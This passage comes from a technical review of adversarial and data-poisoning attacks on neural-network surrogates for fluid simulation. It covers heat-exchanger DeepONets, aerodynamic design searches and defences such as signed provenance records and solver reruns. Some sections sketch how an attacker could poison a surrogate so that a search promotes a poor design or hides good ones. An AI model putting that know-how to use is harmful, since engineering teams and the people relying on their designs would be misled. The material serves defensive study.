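A surrogate that monitors an industrial plant also depends on outside measurements. It may form part of a digital twin, a running simulation that uses live sensor readings to estimate conditions where no sensor fits. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a few inputs could mislead such a model. Like the GenCast attack, this is an evasion attack. The tests used a simulated benchmark, not a real plant or a working digital twin. The study is relevant to poisoning because four models with almost the same test error behaved very differently under attack.

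### Four models of one heat exchanger

The benchmark is a rectangular channel with heated walls, similar to designs for advanced reactors. Each model takes 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat flux (the rate at which heat enters through the wall) at 100 points along the channel. It predicts the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. Roy and colleagues computed 1,546 steady, laminar flows with a conventional solver and kept 310 for testing.

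All four models are variants or relatives of DeepONet. S-DeepONet reads the heat-flux values in sequence with a recurrent network. POD-DeepONet builds each predicted field from 32 fixed shapes extracted from the training flows. NOMAD multiplies the branch and trunk outputs together and passes the result through another network, while MIMONet concatenates them. Their reported relative L2 test errors were between 1.3% and 1.5%.

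The attacker can query the model but can't see its weights. A search program changes up to ten inputs and looks for the combination that moves the prediction furthest. Every false value must be within one standard deviation of the training average, well inside the exchanger's operating range. The table shows how often the search moved the prediction by more than 30% and the largest change it found for each model.

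| Model | 1 input changed | 3 inputs changed | 10 inputs changed | Largest change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 63% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 48% |
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38% |

The abstract attributes errors of 37–63% to changes in fewer than 1% of the inputs, or one of the 102. But no single-input attack caused an error above 40% in any model. The largest errors, in S-DeepONet and NOMAD, required changing three to ten inputs.

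The larger attacks were also easier to detect. Roy and colleagues checked whether each prediction fell within the normal spread of clean predictions. Every successful single-input attack passed this check, but only 0–28% of successful attacks on three or more inputs did.

Other numbers in the paper cast doubt on the clean error of about 1.5%. The models' outputs were scaled to between −1 and 1, and their mean squared error on held-out data was 0.012–0.014. If that error was computed on the scaled outputs, as is usual, the root-mean-square error is at least about 0.11 and the relative L2 error is at least about 11%. The attacks would then have multiplied the clean error by at most three to six, not by 25 to 42 as Roy and colleagues report. They also describe displaced hot spots, but the four fields they scored did not include temperature.

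### How concentrated and how large the sensitivity is

To explain the differences between models, Roy and colleagues measured how strongly each input affects the whole predicted field. Let sᵢ be the size of the change in the field per unit change in input i. The effective number of sensitive inputs is

d = (Σᵢ sᵢ)² / Σᵢ sᵢ²

The value of d ranges from 1, when only one input matters, to 102, when all 102 inputs matter equally. A low d helps an attacker who can change only a few inputs, but the damage also depends on how large the sensitivities are. Roy and colleagues therefore explain vulnerability by both the concentration and the size of the sensitivities.

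The paper measures the size of a model's sensitivity by averaging sᵢ over the inputs. POD-DeepONet has the lowest average, although single-input attacks succeeded against it most often. The average is misleading here because nearly all of POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is to one input, and the other 101 inputs pull the average down.

A rough calculation resolves the puzzle. Suppose each model has d equally sensitive inputs and the rest have no effect. The sensitivity of each of the d inputs is then 102 times the average, divided by d. The next table shows the combined effect of changing one, three or ten of these inputs, assuming all the changes push the prediction in the same direction. Sensitivities are in thousandths of the paper's units.

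| Model | Effective number of sensitive inputs | Average sensitivity | Effect of 1 change | Effect of 3 changes | Effect of 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 0.3 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 0.8 | 19 | 56 | 82 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 2.2 | 7 | 21 | 72 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 2.3 | 7 | 22 | 73 |

This calculation reproduces most of the experimental ranking. POD-DeepONet is the most vulnerable to a single change, but more changes have almost no further effect on it. S-DeepONet becomes the most vulnerable at three changes, and NOMAD and MIMONet overtake POD-DeepONet at ten. The calculation can't explain why NOMAD did worse than MIMONet. Roy and colleagues attribute this difference to the way NOMAD multiplies its branch and trunk outputs.

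### Why equally accurate models differ

The training data leave most of these sensitivities undetermined. According to the paper, every heat-flux profile has the same shape, half a sine wave, and only its height A varies:

qᵢ = A sin(πzᵢ/H)

where zᵢ is the position along the channel and H is its length. The 100 values therefore always rise and fall together. If gᵢ is the effect of the i-th value on some part of the prediction, a change of ΔA in height changes that part by

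ΔA Σᵢ gᵢ sin(πzᵢ/H)

Training determines this sum but not the individual gᵢ. Two networks can therefore both predict every ordinary flow correctly even if one relies on a few positions and the other on many. The test cases have the same sine-shaped profiles, so they don't reveal this difference either.

An attacker could exploit the same freedom by poisoning the training data with examples that teach the model a false response to an unusual profile. These examples need not affect predictions for ordinary profiles, much as the bump in the wrong-physics backdoor left clean predictions accurate. A larger test set would not reveal the attack if all its profiles had the same shape.

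A large change to one value in these regular heat-flux profiles would be easy to spot, because neighbouring points on a half sine wave with 100 points differ by at most about 3% of its peak. Roy and colleagues argue that altered inputs would pass standard checks because each value stays within its normal range, but comparing neighbouring values would reveal this kind of change. Real heat-flux profiles would be less regular, and the comparison would not detect a change to the incoming fluid's speed or temperature.

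### A changed input has a different correct answer

A change to a flow model's input usually changes the correct answer, unlike a slight change to a photograph. If fluid enters a simple pipe 10% faster, it also moves about 10% faster inside, and an accurate model should predict that.

Roy and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the model's own prediction:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f is the model, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. This is a reasonable measure of harm to an operator, because the real exchanger is still in state x while the screen shows the prediction for x′. But a perfect solver would also mislead the operator if it received false readings. To find out how much of the damage comes from a flaw in the network, one has to compare f(x′) with S(x′), the solver's answer for the altered input.

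Roy and colleagues did not make that comparison. When an attack changes only the incoming fluid's speed or temperature, the altered input is another ordinary operating point, where the model should be about as accurate as on the test set, so a large shift in its prediction would be mostly correct. The model may well be wrong when an attack puts a false value in the middle of a heat-flux profile, because no training flow has such a profile.

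Two further experiments give indirect evidence of whether the shifts in prediction are model errors or correct responses to the changed inputs. Random changes within the same limits moved predictions by more than 30% in fewer than 9% of cases. This shows that an attacker has to search for the right change, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong, because random changes would also usually miss an input that has a strong and correct effect. Testing attacks designed for one model on the others gives stronger evidence. Single-input attacks that worked on S-DeepONet moved the other three models' predictions by more than 30% in only 2–6% of cases. If the true flow had changed that much, accurate models should have agreed. Part of the shift is therefore probably an error in S-DeepONet, although a true change slightly below 30% could produce the same result.

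Roy and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions of several model designs, since few attacks mislead all of them. However, designs trained on the same poisoned data could make the same error.

Running the solver on the altered inputs would have settled the question, but each run took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, so 50 runs would have needed about 38 to 75 hours. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators* (Adesoji and Chen, 2022), the first published robustness study of FNOs, found that errors grew quickly with the size of the input change, especially on Darcy flow and the Navier-Stokes equations. But as *Towards Universal Solvers* (Sun, 2025) points out, that study also used the stored solution for the most similar input instead of solving each altered input. That solution can be far off where the flow responds strongly to small changes.

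### Adversarial training with a solver

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked inputs. Sun puts a solver inside this process. For a small change δ, the gap between model and solver changes by roughly

(J_f − J_S)δ

where J_f and J_S describe how the model and the solver respond to small input changes. If both respond in the same way, the gap does not grow, however sensitive they are. Sun's attack therefore searches for changes to which they respond differently, using gradients from both. The solver also supplies the correct answer for each altered input.

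In the strongest attack on Burgers' equation, Sun compared two ways of choosing the changes. Changes chosen to move the model's prediction, as in the heat-exchanger study, produced an average gap of 0.10 between model and solver, while changes chosen to widen that gap produced an average of 0.73. The measure that Roy and colleagues used can therefore miss a model's worst errors as well as count correct responses as errors.

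Adversarial training reduced the increase in loss caused by an attack to about a third of its previous size on Burgers' equation and about a sixth on Darcy flow. Training on randomly changed inputs paired with the original answers is risky because the correct answer may change with the input. It made the Burgers model almost five times more vulnerable, although it helped on Darcy flow.

On Darcy flow, the method made the model more accurate for unfamiliar kinds of input but somewhat less accurate for ordinary ones. Computing the solver's gradients requires keeping the intermediate states of the whole simulation in memory, which limited the two-dimensional Navier-Stokes test to six rounds of training. Accuracy improved on 364 of 402 data sets with unfamiliar inputs, but on only 1,015 of 1,442 in a broader collection. Sun did not compare other training methods on that problem.

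In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) use the solver without its gradients. Their active-learning method repeatedly attacks the current model, solves the equations for inputs similar to those the model handled badly, and adds the results to the training set. It also adds ordinary examples, and increases their share if the error on clean inputs rises. A second defence, input denoising, compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers, expands them again, and blends the result with the original input.

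The tests of these defences used a DeepONet for the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, with 600 solver runs for each method. The attack added a smooth bump to the starting flow, and the error under attack was measured against the solver's answer for the altered flow.

| Training method | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps on 60% of the inputs | 3.97% | 4.53% |
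| Denoising only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning only | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The last row is suspicious because its worst error is lower than its clean error. The attacker could choose a bump of height zero, which leaves the input unchanged, so this should never happen on the same test flows. Either the two columns come from different flows or the search missed the worst bumps.

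Roy, Chakraborty and Alam's suggestion that denoising filters out the attack is also doubtful, because about a dozen numbers can describe such a smooth bump, so it would easily pass through a bottleneck of 32. Removing the bump would also be a mistake, because the correct answer includes its effect. Denoising lowered the error on clean data too, so it may simply have made the network easier to train. The bumps could reach 30–60% of the flow's typical peak, so this test differs from changing a few readings in a heat exchanger.

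### Calling the solver only for chosen states

In *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics*, Chen, Cao and Zhang (2026) attacked Fourier neural operators and convolutional U-Nets on three two-dimensional flows. *Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found both designs fragile and judged conventional adversarial training impractical, because every altered input needs a new simulation. New simulations take little compute for Burgers' equation but not for turbulence.

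Dai and colleagues reduced the number of simulations by choosing the difficult states before running the solver. They worked on three-dimensional turbulence with 128 grid points per side. They wanted to keep a surrogate stable over long rollouts, in which its own errors carry it into states the training data do not cover.

The error from keeping the original answer for an altered state depends on how the state was altered. In measurements over one time step, the real flow retained about 94% of an error like those the surrogate makes, but only 42% of random fine-scale noise. The original answer is therefore a tolerable approximation after adding such noise, but it is wrong by almost the whole error for the states a rollout reaches.

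Their final training set has 242 chosen states, each followed by four frames of new simulation. Of these, 132 come from the surrogate's own rollouts and 66 from attacks that use only the surrogate. For the other 44, they used the solver to find one disturbance that the flow amplifies and one that it strongly damps. With these additions, the median rollout lasted 721 steps before its energy left a realistic range or the flow froze, up from 21 without them. Adding a similar amount of ordinary simulation data raised the median to only 47 steps.

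The result has some bearing on security. The largest one-step growth in a small disturbance that Dai and colleagues could find fell from a factor of 2.86 to 1.01, close to the 1.04 they found for the real flow. But they did not test the improved model against an attacker trying to produce a particular false forecast. The gain was also much smaller for an FNO, which went from 17 steps to 35.

Choosing by ordinary test error would have meant picking the wrong model here too. The stabilised surrogate lasted the longest, even though its one-step validation loss was the highest of all the U-Nets compared, at 1.7 times that of the original.

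All these training methods rely on the solver for the right answers. If someone has changed the viscosity value in the solver, the methods would train the surrogate more thoroughly on the wrong flow.

### Attacks in five scientific fields

In *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models for weather, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, nuclear matter and wireless communication. Small, deliberately chosen changes disrupted predictions in every field, though the pattern of failure varied. Some of the same researchers also carried out the audit of FNOs and U-Nets, so the two studies are not fully independent.

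The fluid-dynamics test shows that a PINN can also be vulnerable. An earlier version of the study, *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (2024), describes the test in detail. The PINN, NNfoil-C, predicts the flow around wing sections of many shapes at different speeds and angles. Zhang and colleagues shifted the coordinates of points on the wing's surface by 3% but left the shape and flow conditions unchanged. Over six cases, the error in surface pressure generally stayed below 10% with random shifts, while deliberately chosen shifts almost always pushed it above 10%, and in some cases up to 20%.

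Here, too, some of the change may be correct, because a PINN given shifted coordinates predicts the pressure at a different place, and pressure varies steeply near the front of a wing. If the 3% refers to the wing's length from front to back, the shift is a quarter of the thickness of a typical section whose thickness is 12% of that length. Some shifted points could lie inside the wing, where there is no flow to predict. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with the reference pressures on the original surface, so the error figures include these effects.

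Their chemistry test avoids this problem. They moved the atoms of a methane molecule by about 1% and recalculated the correct energy and forces with a conventional program. The network's predictions were still severely off from these values, especially for the chosen movements. This is better evidence of a real weakness in the network, although the network models molecules rather than fluid flow.

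## How a poisoned surrogate could affect aerodynamic design

A team designing a wing or a car has time to check a surrogate's predictions, whereas a plant operator may have to act on them at once. Engineers normally recompute the flow around a promising design with a solver, then test it in a wind tunnel and finally in flight or on the road. These checks should expose most false predictions about the chosen shape. However, they don't cover the shapes that the surrogate led the team to reject, and some of the checks depend on the same data or settings as the surrogate.

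### From simulations to a finished design

To train a surrogate, a design team first needs simulations of many shapes, which it can run itself or take from a public collection. Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues (2025) report in *Going with the Speed of Sound* that AirfRANS holds about 1,000 simulated flows around two-dimensional wing sections, and that Emmi-Wing holds 29,727 around three-dimensional wings at speeds up to near the speed of sound. They credit two collections of car simulations, DrivAerML and DrivAerNet++, with making surrogates common in car aerodynamics.

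Many groups train on the same files, so an altered collection could affect all of them. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that about 240 teams entered to build surrogates from 103 AirfRANS simulations, so each simulation made up almost 1% of the training data. The organisers scored errors in the flow, drag and lift, as well as rank correlation, which equals 1 if a surrogate puts the designs in exactly the right order. The test flows also came from AirfRANS, so, as with Turbulent Flow Net, they would not have revealed a change to the whole collection.

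Researchers also share trained models. In *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026) trained a network on nearly 30,000 varied wings and then adapted it to one family of aircraft wings with 450 further simulations. The adapted network's error in predicting the flow at the wing's surface was 0.36%, 84% lower than that of a network trained on the 450 simulations alone. They published the general model for others to adapt. If someone had poisoned its training data, everyone who downloaded it would start with the planted error. Adapting the model with clean simulations might remove the error, but probably only for wings similar to the new examples.

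The team then uses the surrogate to search for better shapes. In *On the Challenges of Surrogate-Based Aerodynamic Shape Optimisation*, Rasines and Verstraete describe such a search for a wing section defined by ten numbers. A solver first computes 100 varied shapes, and the surrogate learns from the results. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best shapes so far, then produces ten generations of 300 shapes, scored only by the surrogate. The solver computes the most promising shape, its result joins the training data, and the cycle repeats up to 500 times. The surrogate therefore scores about 3,000 shapes for each one the solver computes in this cycle. Rasines and Verstraete used simple interpolation formulas as surrogates, but a neural network could replace them.

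Computing time explains this imbalance. In *ShapeBench*, a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), one solver run for a delta wing takes about 450 processor-hours. The surrogate takes about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor.

### Why a search finds the errors

An optimiser searches for the lowest predicted drag, so it favours shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates. Suppose 1,000 shapes have the same true drag, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1%. The average error is zero, but the predicted drag of the shape that looks best will typically be about 3.2% too low.

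An attacker can use poisoning to create a larger error on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team uses a surrogate to score 1,000 shapes whose true drag coefficients (drag scaled for size and speed) are evenly spread from 0.250 to 0.300. The surrogate is normally wrong by 1% in either direction, but an attacker has trained it to understate the drag of one mediocre shape by 10%, predicting 0.243 instead of the true 0.270. No other prediction can be lower than 0.2475, so this shape ranks first for low drag.

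The last column of the table shows the opposite attack, which hides the best 100 shapes by overstating their drag by 10%. The rank correlations do not account for the ordinary 1% errors.

| | No attack | One mediocre shape looks better | Best 100 shapes look worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in drag | 1% | 1.009% | 1.9% |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| True drag of the top-ranked shape | About 0.250 | 0.270 | About 0.255 |
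| Solver check of the top 20 | Only ordinary errors | Finds the false winner | Only ordinary errors |

If poisoning makes the surrogate rank a poor design among the best, the test scores hardly change, but checking the top-ranked designs with a solver finds that design immediately. A check of 20 shapes chosen at random would have only a 2% chance of including it. To hide good designs, the attacker has to make the surrogate underrate a whole family of them, since hiding only the best shape would leave others almost as good. This nearly doubles the average error, so a trustworthy test set could reveal it, but a solver check of the top-ranked designs would not.

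The wrong-physics backdoors described earlier need someone to add a trigger to the input. In a design search, the optimiser can reach the poisoned shape without the attacker's help, because it looks for shapes with low predicted drag. A real network would probably spread the error to similar shapes, which would raise the test error somewhat but also make the optimiser more likely to reach an affected shape.

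Design searches already exploit errors in surrogates that nobody has attacked. Fazliani and colleagues used NeuralFoil, a surrogate for wing sections whose drag predictions are wrong by 0.37% on average in ordinary flow and 2.0% after the wing stalls. When they searched for the highest ratio of lift to drag, the predicted ratio was off by about 9% for the best design and by up to 18% for some others. Part of the increase comes from dividing predicted lift by predicted drag. On a car task, every optimiser found shapes with very low predicted drag but unrealistically drooping rear ends.

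Surrogates have performed better in other searches. *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) optimised a wing section with the surrogate and again with the conventional program XFoil, using the same goals and constraints. The two designs performed similarly when analysed in XFoil. Fazliani and colleagues found errors of at most 2.67% when they optimised a wing section for several flight conditions at once. Constraints and multiple conditions may make it harder for a search to exploit an isolated error, but they would protect less against a poisoned error that appeared under all the conditions.

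### A wing that seems safe

Liu and Liang illustrate the danger of their backdoor with a wing design example, which they did not test. A poisoned surrogate predicts the flow as if the viscosity were higher than it is, and the optimiser accepts a design that would suffer boundary-layer separation in reality. The slow layer of air next to the surface would break away, and the wing would lose lift and gain drag.

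The direction of the error is doubtful for most wings. Aircraft usually fly at Reynolds numbers in the millions, where extra viscosity tends to make the air separate earlier. Very high viscosity can prevent separation, as it does around a cylinder at Reynolds numbers below about 5, but it also greatly increases friction. When the Reynolds number falls from 1,000 to 5, as it does in Liu and Liang's main Navier-Stokes test, the friction coefficient of a flat plate rises more than tenfold, so an optimiser minimising drag would reject that wing.

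A falsely low viscosity would be more dangerous. Friction in a turbulent boundary layer varies roughly as

Re^(−1/5)

so halving the viscosity lowers the predicted friction by about 13%. It could also make the air appear to stay attached at an angle where it would really separate. Both errors would make a bad wing look better.

### What the later checks catch

A solver run at the correct viscosity should reveal either error before anyone builds the wing. The search by Rasines and Verstraete would also add the correct result to the training data, so the retrained surrogate would predict worse performance for that shape than it had before.

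The team might not realise that someone had tampered with the data, because designs often perform worse in a solver than a surrogate predicts. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026) altered car shapes until a surrogate predicted a 30% cut in drag. They then ran 20 cars from each of several search methods in the solver OpenFOAM, where the five methods with reported figures achieved average cuts of only 14–21%. One reason for the gap is that the surrogate predicted only the drag from air pressure, while the solver included friction. An engineer used to such gaps would probably discard a poisoned design as an ordinary failure and keep using the surrogate.

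A check also has to be independent of the tampering. *CANTO* (Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) used a surrogate to find simplified car shapes with 4.4–20.4% less drag than the best comparable shapes in its data set, and confirmed the gains with the same solver set-up that had produced the training data. This fairly tests the surrogate's accuracy, but if someone had altered the viscosity in that set-up, the surrogate and the solver would have given the same wrong drag.

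Some checks compare a new design only with the training data. Paischer and colleagues searched for an efficient wing and compared each result with the most similar wing in the training set. The best result had a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 18.43, only 1.7% higher than the 18.12 of the best wing in the data. A small bias in the training data could produce a gain of that size, and the comparison could not reveal it because the data for similar wings would probably have the same bias.

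For other datasets, users can't rerun the solver. The car task in *ShapeBench* uses 12,000 simulations that another group ran under a restricted software licence and released as fixed files. Fazliani and colleagues had no matching solver for new shapes, so they had to judge the optimised cars with the surrogate and plausibility checks.

Wind-tunnel measurements avoid this problem because they don't depend on the training data. But even sound simulations differ somewhat from measurements. In a comparison by Rasines and Verstraete, two solvers predicted that a wing section's drag would start to rise steeply at 0.764 and 0.766 times the speed of sound, while the wind-tunnel value was 0.780. A shift of 1% or 2% from poisoning could pass for an ordinary difference between simulation and measurement. A large error, such as hidden flow separation, should be obvious if the team tests the flight condition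 in which it occurs.

### Wasted work and lost designs

If later checks catch a design that the poisoned surrogate wrongly ranked best, the main harm is wasted effort. Rasines and Verstraete needed eight flow calculations for each shape, which took more than an hour on a 32-core machine with the more accurate solver. A bad design that reached wind-tunnel testing would waste far more, including the cost of building a physical model.

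Underrated designs are harder to catch than overrated ones, because the search runs the solver only on shapes that the surrogate predicts will perform well. The solver corrects predictions that are too optimistic, but a good design that the surrogate underrates may never be checked. The team would then finish with a safe design that passed every test, without knowing that a better one existed.

False records of failed simulations could have a similar effect. Solvers sometimes fail to reach an answer for an unusual shape, and one search method that Rasines and Verstraete tested avoids shapes close to earlier failures. An attacker who marked successful runs as failures could steer that method away from a good family of designs without falsifying any drag values.

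*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) describes poisoning attacks on three types of neural network used for a different optimisation problem, calculating how much electricity each power plant should generate. The attacks aim to push the calculated generation above what the grid needs. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a complete aerodynamic design process.

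The danger to people is greatest when a team skips the later checks or runs them with the same false data. For example, a small company might go straight from a surrogate to a prototype drone and discover the error only in flight.

### What aviation regulators ask for

In the conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency would let approved organisations use some AI tools without qualification if they fully and independently verify the outputs. Qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its purpose. If organisations rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the agency says they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

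A surrogate that only suggests shapes would probably not need qualification under this approach, provided that engineers verify the final design independently. The paper does not define independent verification, but a second solver run with the same altered viscosity should not count. Verification protects the people who use the final design, but it does not recover better designs that the search rejected.

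EASA also suggests, but does not require, that regulators ask how developers selected, labelled and protected their data sets, and how they detect cyber threats after a system enters service. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March, and the agency had not yet responded to them when AVweb published *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

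The draft European standard *prEN 18282* covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of ready-made components, such as the wing model that Yang and colleagues published. However, the standard is for high-risk AI systems, as the AI Act defines them, and a surrogate that a company uses only to choose between shapes may not be one.

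## Defences available to a simulation laboratory

Researchers have tested almost no defences on poisoned flow models. In April 2026, Roy and colleagues described defences for neural operators as largely unexplored, and the method they proposed in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* protects against altered inputs rather than altered training data. But a laboratory that runs its own solver can recompute its training data and borrow methods from computer security and from research on regression.

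### Signed files and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that an attacker can't feasibly reproduce with a different file. A laboratory can record a data file's hash when the solver finishes and compute it again before training. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed. The TF-Net file holds about 1.8 billion numbers, or roughly 7 GB at four bytes each, and an ordinary processor can hash it in under a minute.

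A hash stored next to the file offers little protection, because someone who can replace the file can replace the hash too. The person responsible for the data can instead sign the hash with a private key, creating a digital signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature.

The main official guidance on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend hashes, quantum-resistant digital signatures and a signed, append-only log. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version and store it as a separate entry. The laboratory should check the database's certificate at every training run and, if the check fails, stop training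 and look for changes. In the TF-Net pipeline, separate entries for the solver output and the 9,870 processed sequences would expose someone who edited the sequences later.

The agencies also warn about data sets that consist of web links, because someone else can buy an expired web address and put different files there. An effective attack on one large image collection could cost as little as $60. The agencies advise curators to publish a hash of each linked file, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. TF-Net's download link has no such hash.

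The laboratory needs a record of which files belong together as well as a hash of each file. If an attacker links a starting flow to the output for a different viscosity, both files are genuine and their hashes still match. Liu and Liang sketch a record with six entries for each training pair: a sample number, a number for the underlying starting flow, the physical constant, the solver version, and hashes of the input and output. The laboratory signs this record before anyone processes the data further, and the training program checks every pair against it. A relinked pair would match either no record or one with the wrong viscosity. The check would also detect a bump added to the starting flow, because the input's hash would change.

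A valid signature doesn't prove that the data are correct. If someone changes the viscosity before the run, the laboratory will sign the wrong flows, and every later check of the signature will succeed. The NSA and agencies in several other countries note in follow-up guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, March 2026), that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source and can't reveal changes made before publication. To reduce this risk, a program should copy the viscosity into the record from the running solver, and the laboratory should compare it with the value in the original specification.

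### Recomputing a random sample

To find out whether the stored answers were right when someone signed them, a laboratory can run the solver again and compare. It doesn't have to repeat every simulation. If a fraction α of the archive is wrong and the laboratory picks k examples at random, the chance that it picks at least one wrong example is

1 − (1 − α)^k

The table shows how many reruns give a chance of about 95%, and the computing time for two solvers. One takes 2.2 seconds per flow, like the two-dimensional solver that Li and colleagues compared with their FNO. The other takes an hour, about as long as the heat-exchanger solver that Roy and colleagues used.

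| Share of examples altered | Reruns needed | Time at 2.2 seconds each | Time at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 20 seconds | 9 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 2 minutes | 2.5 days |
| 1% | 300 | 11 minutes | 12.5 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 125 days |

When the altered fraction α is small, the laboratory needs about 3/α reruns. Liu and Liang's main Navier-Stokes attack on the FNO altered 30% of the data, so nine reruns would probably include an altered flow. Their smallest successful attack on Burgers' equation altered 5%, so the same check would take 59 reruns. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of altered examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, checking a larger archive takes more reruns. With 250 altered examples in a million, the laboratory would need about 12,000.

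If an attacker changes the viscosity in the solver's configuration file, every example is wrong, so the laboratory can detect the change by rerunning just one. This works only if the laboratory uses a clean copy of the solver and takes the intended viscosity from a record that the attacker could not reach.

The laboratory should choose the sample after the archive is final and keep the choice secret. Otherwise an attacker could leave the sampled examples unaltered. The laboratory should also repeat the preprocessing with a trusted copy of the script and compare the result with the data the network will receive.

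The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every wrong example it picks. If the comparison reveals only a fraction d of them, α becomes αd. If 1% of the archive has been altered and half of the alterations are too small to notice, the laboratory needs about 600 reruns instead of 300.

Signatures and reruns detect different changes, as the next table shows. The entries are deduced from how the two methods work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either method on a poisoned flow archive.

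| Change | Hash of each file | Signed record of each pair | Reruns at the intended constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a stored field after signing | Detected | Detected | Detected if in the sample |
| Someone links an input to the output for another viscosity | Missed | Detected | Detected if in the sample |
| Someone enters the wrong viscosity before the run | Missed | Detected if the record holds the value the solver used | Detected by the first rerun |
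| Someone makes the solver report the intended viscosity but use another | Missed | Missed, unless the laboratory also verifies the solver program | Detected by the first rerun with a clean solver |
| An attacker who can sign records alters some examples | Missed | Missed | Detected if in the sample |

### Turbulent flows and measurements

Comparing a rerun with the stored flow is harder when the flow is turbulent. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A program that runs on many processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and a chaotic flow amplifies the tiny differences in rounding.

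The growth is roughly exponential. The time in which a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.7 is called the Lyapunov time. Rounding errors in double precision are about 10⁻¹⁶ of the value, so they reach 1% after

ln(0.01 / 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 32

If the archive stores numbers in single precision, with errors of about 10⁻⁷, a rerun from a stored snapshot departs from the original by 1% after about 12 Lyapunov times. Beyond that point, two runs can differ completely in where each eddy is, even if nobody has tampered with either.

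The laboratory's simplest defence is to restart the solver from a stored snapshot, advance it a few steps and compare the result with the next stored snapshot. In the Taylor-Green vortex, doubling the viscosity from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the velocity by only 0.2% in 0.1 time units, but this is still trillions of times larger than double-precision rounding error. The rerun should use the same solver version and grid, because differences between numerical methods could easily exceed 0.2%.

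A short rerun also requires the complete state of the flow. TF-Net's file contains velocities without temperature, so nobody could restart the convection simulation exactly from it. Snapshots reduced to a coarser grid lack the small eddies. Laboratories therefore need to keep some full restart files, preferably signed, even if the network never trains on them.

If no restart files exist, the laboratory can compare statistics such as the average drag or the energy spectrum. These settle down over a long run even when individual eddies differ, but they do so slowly. If a quantity fluctuates with standard deviation σ and its fluctuations last for a time τ, its average over a run of length T has a typical error of about

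σ √(2τ / T)

If drag fluctuates by 10%, a 1% shift in its mean between two runs stands out at three standard errors only if each run lasts about 3,600τ, where τ is the drag's integral correlation time. Statistics also can't reveal that an attacker has swapped outputs between starting flows at the same viscosity, because the archive still contains the same flows.

Rerunning a simulation can't check measured data. An instrument's digital signature shows that a reading came from it, but not that the instrument measured correctly. The best substitute for a rerun is a second instrument that the same attacker can't reach. A laboratory can also search the data for recurring false patterns, as SafeTime does for forecasting models, though no one appears to have tried this on flow data.

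### Dropping examples that fit badly

A laboratory can try to make its training program ignore any false examples that reach it. One early method is TRIM, from a 2018 study of linear regression by Jagielski and colleagues. TRIM fits a model to some of the data, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats. It works if the false examples fit worse than the genuine ones.

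How well trimming works depends on the attack. If nothing in the inputs shows which examples have the wrong viscosity, the network learns the average of the two answers. If a fraction α of the examples is wrong and the answers differ by D, the network's error is αD on the genuine examples and (1 − α)D on the false ones. For the Taylor-Green vortex at t = 10, with D = 18% and α = 30%, the errors are about 5% and 13%, so trimming should work well. For a model that advances 0.1 time units at a time, D is only 0.2% and the errors are 0.06% and 0.14%, a difference that an ordinary training error of 1% would hide.

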